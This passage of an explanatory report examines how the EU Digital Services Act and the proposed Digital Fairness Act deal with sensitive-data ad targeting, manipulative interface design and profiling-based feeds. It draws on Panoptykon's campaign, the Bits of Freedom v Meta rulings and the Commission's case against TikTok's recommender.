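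Article 26(3) went further in one respect than the open letter of September 2021, which would have let users turn profiling on. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) confirm that the prohibition applies even where the GDPR would permit the processing, for instance because the user has given explicit consent. But the article covers only online platforms, which are services that store and publicly spread what their users post. Surveillance advertising can also appear on a newspaper's own pages or in a weather app, where the GDPR remained the main limit.

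Article 25 prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users or otherwise materially impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. Its second paragraph excludes practices already covered by the GDPR or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. The GDPR covers a cookie banner with a bright "accept" button and a hidden "refuse" link, because the banner requests consent, while the directive covers a false claim that a hotel has one room left. Article 25 therefore does not apply to the banners that campaigners had complained about most.

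The exclusion did not make those banners legal. Shortly before the plenary vote, France had fined Google and Facebook a combined $238 million over such consent buttons. The exclusion mainly affects who enforces the rules and what powers they have. Under the DSA, the Commission supervises the largest platforms itself and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. Many GDPR cases against the same companies have to go through the data protection authority in Ireland, where the companies have their European headquarters. Meyer described that authority as under-resourced.

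### Would Article 26(3) have stopped Joanna's advertisements?

Article 26(3) restricts which data platforms can use to target an advertisement, but not the advertisement's subject, so a charity can still show an appeal for a sick child to everyone in Poland. Joanna's case depends on whether Facebook used health data to target her.

Two rulings by the EU Court of Justice have made this more likely. In case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, Lithuanian law required people in public posts to publish declarations that named their partners. The Court held that a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation, so the declarations contained sensitive data. Zard and colleagues conclude from the ruling that data are sensitive if someone can work out a protected trait from them by "comparison or deduction". Case C-252/21, decided in July 2023, concerned Meta's practice of linking users' accounts to data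 from other websites and apps. The Court held that data about a visit to a website on a sensitive subject can be sensitive, even if the conclusion drawn from the visit is false or the company wasn't looking for it.

Negotiators had agreed on Article 26(3) in April 2022, before either judgment. Because the article uses the GDPR's definition, the Court's judgments widened the article's scope, and may have restored much of what Parliament lost when the phrase "reveal or infer" was dropped.

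The first version of the leukaemia appeal in the 2021 study relied on an interest in the disease that Facebook had inferred from Joanna's behaviour. This was profiling, and under the two rulings the interest probably counts as health data. Facebook could not argue in its defence that she did not have leukaemia. It could argue that an interest in a disease reveals nothing about a person's own health, since doctors and grieving relatives have such interests too. That argument is weaker after C-252/21, but no court has settled it for advertising interests of this kind.

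The charity aimed the later version of its appeal simply at women in Poland and used no sensitive data, so only Facebook's delivery could have broken the rule. Zard and colleagues distinguish three readings of Article 26(3). Under the narrowest, the article covers only an advertiser's explicit choice of a sensitive category, so the later appeal would be legal. A broader reading adds criteria that indirectly reveal a trait, such as regular visits to a church, but the appeal would still be legal because the charity had chosen none. The broadest reading covers any processing that could reveal such a trait. The appeal would then be illegal if Facebook's software relied on, say, how long Joanna had looked at earlier posts about cancer, but outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

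The advertising industry favours a narrow reading. In its comments on the data protection board's draft guidelines, IAB Europe asked that data count as sensitive only if a company intended to infer the sensitive trait and did so. This would exempt most ad delivery software, which optimises for clicks and doesn't need to label the traits it finds. It is also hard to reconcile with the Court's position that the company's aim is irrelevant. Zard and colleagues, by contrast, would treat algorithmic targeting as prohibited in principle unless the platform can disclose the criteria it used.

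Article 26(3) would probably have stopped the first version of the appeal and might well have allowed the second. Advertisements targeted by an interest in "parenting" would have been legal, because being a parent is not a special category. Panoptykon's ban on inferences would have covered all of these, if a regulator could see what the delivery software was doing.

### Enforcement and the Digital Fairness Act

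The clearest early effect of Article 26(3) was on LinkedIn. In June 2024, after complaints from civil society organisations and questions from the Commission, the company stopped letting advertisers in the EU target people by their membership of LinkedIn groups, which could reveal traits such as religion or politics. On dark patterns, the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for several breaches, including selling its blue checkmark to anyone when users could take it for proof of identity. Article 25 therefore has some use despite its exclusions.

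Anyone who bought an advertisement on LinkedIn could see the site's group targeting. Delivery is much harder to check, and the explanations that platforms must attach to advertisements help little. Zard and colleagues examined YouTube, X, Facebook and Instagram and found that users almost never learn whether the advertiser or the platform chose the criteria. Panoptykon had criticised the 2020 draft for this. In an experiment on YouTube, users who had opted out of personalisation saw explanations that mentioned only age and general location, although their search terms had triggered the advertisements. Many smaller platforms rely on an industry standard with three labels, "profiling", "basic advertising" and "precise geo-location". The European Commission study likewise finds that the DSA has not made it clearer whether large platforms' measures against harmful advertising work.

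On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act, a regulation that would replace the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), Article 10 of the proposal would extend the ban on deceptive interfaces to every trader that sells to consumers online, closing the gap left by Article 25. An annex lists designs that would always be illegal, and the Commission could add to it without a new law. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome that power but want it to cover unfair offline practices too. Under the proposal, the Commission could also investigate large cross-border cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

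The proposal changes less for advertising. Article 12 would extend the DSA's limits on sensitive data and on minors to traders outside online platforms, such as shops and apps. It exempts platforms already subject to the DSA rules, so Facebook's duties towards someone like Joanna would not change. Article 12 also leaves out a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, which the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment had included. That ban might have covered her case without any argument over what counts as health data. A revised general test of unfairness recognises that a "specific misfortune" can make a consumer vulnerable, and a parent's death could qualify, but someone would have to prove each case.

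Dachwitz criticises the Commission for not addressing tracking and the trade in personal data, although its own 570-page study had just documented the damage and suggested changes to the DSA. He attributes the proposal to a deregulatory mood in Brussels and hopes for a separate "Digital Advertising Act". Meineck's *Fünf Gründe, warum der Digital Fairness Act ein Schluffi-Gesetz ist* (2026) ("Five reasons why the Digital Fairness Act is a slacker's law") also calls the treatment of personalised advertising too lenient. Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the law enters into force.

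## How much control over their feeds did users get?

Very large platforms must now offer people in the EU at least one feed that does not rely on profiling. Panoptykon had wanted that feed to be the default. It had also asked for user control over what a platform's ranking system is optimized for and a right to have someone else rank the posts, but the law includes neither. Since 2023, Panoptykon has relied more on another part of the DSA, the duty to reduce systemic risks, which the Commission is now using against TikTok.

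### Defaults, settings and outside rankers

Turning profiling off by default would mainly affect people who never open the settings. The platform would still choose what replaced the profile, such as each post's date or overall popularity. Control over goals and parameters would let a user tell Facebook to favour variety over reactions, for example, or to ignore how long she pauses on a post. Facebook would still write the software and could restrict its functions. With a third-party recommender, she could replace Facebook's ranking and keep her account and contacts.

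Suppose a user has three posts waiting in her feed, and an outside service scores posts for reliability from 0 to 100. The figures are invented.

| Post | Predicted chance of a reaction | Posted | Reliability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous rumour that a hospital is hiding an outbreak | 12% | 2 hours ago | 10 |
| Friend's holiday photo | 8% | 10 minutes ago | 50 |
| Local newspaper's report on the hospital | 3% | 5 hours ago | 90 |

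Ranking by predicted engagement puts the rumour first, then the photo, then the report. Ranking by date puts the photo first, but the rumour still comes before the report, and an anonymous page can stay near the top by posting more often. Only ranking by reliability score puts the report first. But someone has to set the scores, and the 50 for the photo is arbitrary, because reliability means little for a holiday picture.

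A third-party recommender would split the work of providing a feed between two companies. The platform would still store the posts, remove illegal ones and run the app. When a user opened the app, the platform would send her chosen service a list of posts she was allowed to see, with details such as author, time and text. The service would rank the posts and send the list back for the platform to display. Bluesky, a smaller social network, already lets outside developers supply feeds in roughly this way.

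The most serious objection is privacy. A service that personalises a feed needs to know something about the reader, and it may also see posts by her friends, who never agreed to share them with it. Cambridge Analytica got most of its Facebook data through a quiz app that collected information about the friends of people who installed it. The open letter of September 2021 said that outside services would have to obey the GDPR, but the platforms Panoptykon was complaining about had to obey it too. It would help more if the service published scores for public posts and the user's phone did the sorting, because the service would then never learn who was reading. This would work for reliability scores, but not for a service that has to learn the user's tastes.

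Outside services would also create security risks. A fraudster could offer a free "good news" feed and slip scams into it. Someone would have to vet the services, and a platform doing so would have an incentive to be harsh on its rivals. It's also unclear who would be responsible if an outside feed sent a teenager one video about self-harm after another.

Outside ranking services would also have to pay for servers and staff. Platforms fund their ranking with advertising. An outside service that did the same would have the same reason to keep people scrolling, and one that charged a fee would probably stay small. Panoptykon hoped that start-ups and media organisations would enter the market. This seems most plausible for public broadcasters, which have other income. Solving all these problems looks possible, but it would have taken much more detailed rules on recommenders than the DSA contains.

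### What happened to the demands

Parliament's civil liberties committee, LIBE, backed turning profiling off by default, but this did not become law. Like the Commission's draft, Article 38 only requires very large online platforms to offer an option without profiling, which users have to select.

Panoptykon campaigned hard for third-party recommenders and held a webinar on them in November 2021, soon after the leak of internal Facebook documents known as the Facebook Files. But in January 2022 Parliament refused to give people a right to choose their ranking system. In EDRi's *European Parliament approves rights-respecting DSA* (2022), Iwańska regretted that Europeans would not be able to choose "trusted alternatives to toxic, engagement-based algorithms". She also called the refusal bad news for European companies that could have built such alternatives.

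The demand for adjustable goals and parameters led mostly to disclosure rules. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain in plain language the main parameters of their recommenders, their relative importance and any options for changing them. Platforms that offer several options must let users switch between them easily, but the article does not require platforms to offer any. Verfassungsblog's *Action Recommended* (2023) points out that Article 38 adds only a choice between profiling and no profiling, although it could have given users a say in which data the system may use and where the data come from. It also warns that platforms have strong commercial reasons to hide the option.

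Article 27 improved on the draft by covering smaller platforms as well as very large online platforms. In May 2023 Panoptykon pointed out that the official Polish translation was wrong on this point.

In a Panoptykon Foundation press release in April 2022, three days after the final deal, Głowacka welcomed the option of a feed without profiling as an alternative to feeds that maximise time in front of the screen. But she said there had not been enough "political will" for the more radical changes needed to heal the internet. The law would not require platforms to offer a feed that favoured reliable or high-quality information, or to let outside companies provide one.

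Her welcome was a little too generous, because a feed that doesn't use profiling can still reward engagement. A platform can show everyone whatever is most popular, which in the example above might well be the rumour. Szymielewicz later made a similar complaint, writing that the alternative feeds were either chronological or based on trending topics, which made them irrelevant or drove their quality "to the very bottom".

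### Audits and access to data

Panoptykon had somewhat more success in seeking outside scrutiny of platforms. In early 2022 it and 11 other organisations sent the negotiators a briefing, People vs Big Tech's *Priorities for the Digital Services Act Trilogues*. The briefing asked for access to platform data for non-profit organisations as well as academics, risk assessments that covered all fundamental rights, and the removal of an exemption that let platforms withhold trade secrets. It did not mention third-party recommenders, which Parliament had already refused.

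Parliament supported the campaigners on data access. But according to AlgorithmWatch's *EU Parliament approves its negotiating position on the DSA*, the Council wanted to keep the trade secrets exemption, and the Commission still insisted that researchers have an academic affiliation.

The final Article 40 is a compromise. Vetted researchers can request internal data if they belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research. Researchers at other non-profit bodies can get data already public on the platform. A platform can object that a request would expose trade secrets, but a regulator decides. The 2021 letter had specifically included journalists, but the article gives them no separate right of access.

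Under Article 37, platforms still choose and pay their own auditors, although the letter had called for audits by public bodies or by auditors vetted by the regulator. The risk assessments cover all fundamental rights, as Panoptykon had asked.

### From choosing a feed to reducing risks

The DSA's risk assessments offered another way to change the feeds. Article 34 requires VLOPs to assess how their services, including their recommenders, might harm fundamental rights, elections, public health or users' wellbeing, among other things. Article 35 then requires the platforms to reduce those risks, if necessary by changing the recommender. This could help people who never change their settings. But the company makes the first assessment itself, and neither article defines a good ranking.

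The first assessments were due in late August 2023. Szymielewicz and Głowacka (2023), in *Fixing Recommender Systems*, gave the Commission a checklist for reviewing them. Szymielewicz was then also an adviser to the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The briefing describes six ways in which recommenders might create systemic risks:

- They amplify content that almost breaks a platform's rules, because it gets strong reactions.
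- They give more reach to users who provoke others.
- They boost some voices and suppress others.
- They exploit the vulnerabilities of individual users.
- They encourage compulsive use.
- They distribute content or advertisements in discriminatory ways.

The briefing fairly calls these hypotheses, since outside researchers had little data with which to establish causes, but some of the evidence is striking. *The Wall Street Journal* ran more than 100 automated TikTok accounts, and when accounts lingered on videos about weight loss and exercise, these subjects soon made up more than half of the videos in their feeds. After a change to its ranking in 2018, Facebook gave an emoji reaction, including the angry one, five times the weight of a like. The company chose this weighting and later reversed it, and an auditor with access to the weights could have questioned it.

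Szymielewicz and Głowacka wanted platforms to disclose which signals their recommender systems use, how important each one is, and the loss function, which is the formula that defines what a model is trained to get right. They also asked how often users fell into "rabbit holes" of increasingly narrow content, and whether people who chose a chronological feed spent less time on the platform.

In March 2024 Panoptykon and the campaign network People vs Big Tech followed this with *Safe by Default*, a briefing on replacing engagement-based ranking with safer, "human centric" systems. Panoptykon also joined a submission on the Commission's planned election guidelines. The guidelines, published that month, suggest showing fact-checked falsehoods to fewer people.

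Szymielewicz's later article builds on this work and sets out several alternatives. "Bridging-based ranking" favours posts that get constructive reactions from people who usually disagree. In the example above, the rumour would lose its place if only people who already distrusted the hospital liked it. Another method ranks credible news outlets higher on political subjects, using signals such as transparent ownership and editorial standards. She admits that agreeing on criteria for quality is "easier said than done". Panoptykon itself favours safer defaults and personalisation that the user starts and controls.

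There is good evidence that platforms can change their ranking quickly. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Facebook prepared 63 emergency measures against inflammatory and misleading posts and used dozens of them, but the public still knows little about what the measures did. Szymielewicz harshly criticized the first round of risk assessments, saying the companies had reused old material and concentrated on content moderation instead of design.

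### The feed without profiling in practice

Article 38 had its first serious test in September 2025, when the digital rights organisation Bits of Freedom sued Meta in Amsterdam. Fabbri (2026) explains in *Ineffective by design* that Facebook and Instagram both had a feed without profiling, but it was hard to find, and the profiled feed came back whenever a user reopened the app or moved between sections.

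On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court found that this breached Articles 27 and 38. Bits of Freedom (2025) quotes the judge as saying that a choice that does not persist conflicts with the DSA's purpose of giving users "genuine autonomy". The court said that having to choose repeatedly led to "choice fatigue". It ordered Meta to remember each user's choice and to make the option easy to reach on the home pages and in Reels, the short-video section. Meta would have to pay €100,000 for each day it failed to comply, up to €5 million.

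Meta told the court that the changes would take 6 to 12 months. It also argued that any order should end with the Dutch parliamentary election in October 2025. It made the changes by 6 January 2026, about three months after the judgment, for all but roughly 4% of users, who had to wait until at least mid-March.

Meta appealed, but just before the hearing it stopped contesting the breach. According to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment of 10 March, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), the company still disagreed and would argue the point in full proceedings. The court doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. It rejected Bits of Freedom's complaint that the small downward arrow leading to the other feed on Instagram's iPhone app was too obscure. The organisation had also objected that the feed without profiling lacked essential functions, but the court did not consider this because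 no claim depended on it. This leaves a large gap, because even a lasting choice does little for users if the alternative feed is poor.

By late August 2026 Meta seemed to be following all the orders, according to Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) ("From now on the choice is yours, not Meta's"). Meta had by then taken the case to the Dutch Supreme Court. The rulings so far are provisional and apply only in the Netherlands. In EDRi's *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), Bits of Freedom's director, Evelyn Austin, accused Meta of continuing to break the law in other European countries.

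The EDPB has since taken a similar view for the whole EU. In guidelines adopted on 17 September 2026, it advises platforms to present both kinds of feed equally, not to nudge users towards the profiled one, and to respect their choice. Platforms should also stop collecting and processing data to profile people while they use the non-profiled feed.

Meta had objected to the draft, saying that neither the DSA nor the GDPR requires equal presentation or such a halt to profiling. The EDPB (2026) kept both points but clarified that the second concerns profiling "for the purpose of recommendations", so the advice may not stop a platform from profiling the same users for advertising. The guidelines now also address whether a platform should keep to a user's choice until she actively changes it, which was the main issue in the Dutch case. They are not binding in the way a law is, and equal presentation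 is less than the default Panoptykon wanted.

It is hard to say how many people would use a better version of the option. Szymielewicz writes that few choose it now and that many who try it switch back, but she gives no figures. In August 2025 the Commission was still looking for a contractor to find out how often users switched to a feed without profiling. Low use would not prove that people prefer profiling, since platforms have made the alternative hard to find, quick to disappear or unpleasant to use. The Dutch case could provide better evidence. If Meta published the share of users who choose each feed in the Netherlands and in Belgium, for instance, researchers could estimate how much difference the new design makes.

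### The Commission's case against TikTok

The Commission, meanwhile, has used the risk rules to challenge the profiled feed itself. On 6 February 2026 it preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and the highly personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as the time minors spend on the app at night. The Commission thought TikTok would have to change the basic design of its service, including the recommender. DW reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false" and promised to challenge them by every available means.

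After further findings in July on the protection of minors, the Commission issued a third set on 6 November, focused on the recommender. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes how the feed shows more of whatever a user interacts with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that officials said this was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based ranking. The officials had analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, and had deliberately chosen legal videos that TikTok's own rules allow. They were concerned about the effect of seeing hundreds of similar videos in a row.

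The Commission found that refreshing TikTok's feed helped only briefly and that the "not interested" button stopped working after a while. Similarly, in Panoptykon's 2023 study, hiding posts reduced the unwanted ones Joanna saw for only a few days. The Commission's findings make her case look less isolated, but outsiders cannot check its tests because officials keep the methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them. The officials also said they had not needed the exact algorithm. That somewhat weakens the case for the very detailed disclosures Panoptykon had asked for, at least where a regulator can obtain internal documents and run its own tests.

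Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, found that TikTok's 2025 risk report acknowledges the danger of repeated exposure and describes software that spreads similar videos out. But TikTok supports its "medium" rating for the remaining risk by citing removals of videos that break its rules. The software deals with videos that TikTok allows, so the number of removals cannot show whether it works.

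The Commission wants TikTok to base recommendations more on what users say they want and less on signals such as how long they watch. This is close to the personalisation Panoptykon favours. TikTok rejected the November findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026). It can still examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine. The Commission's proposed KIDS Act, introduced in September 2026, would also prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to minors.
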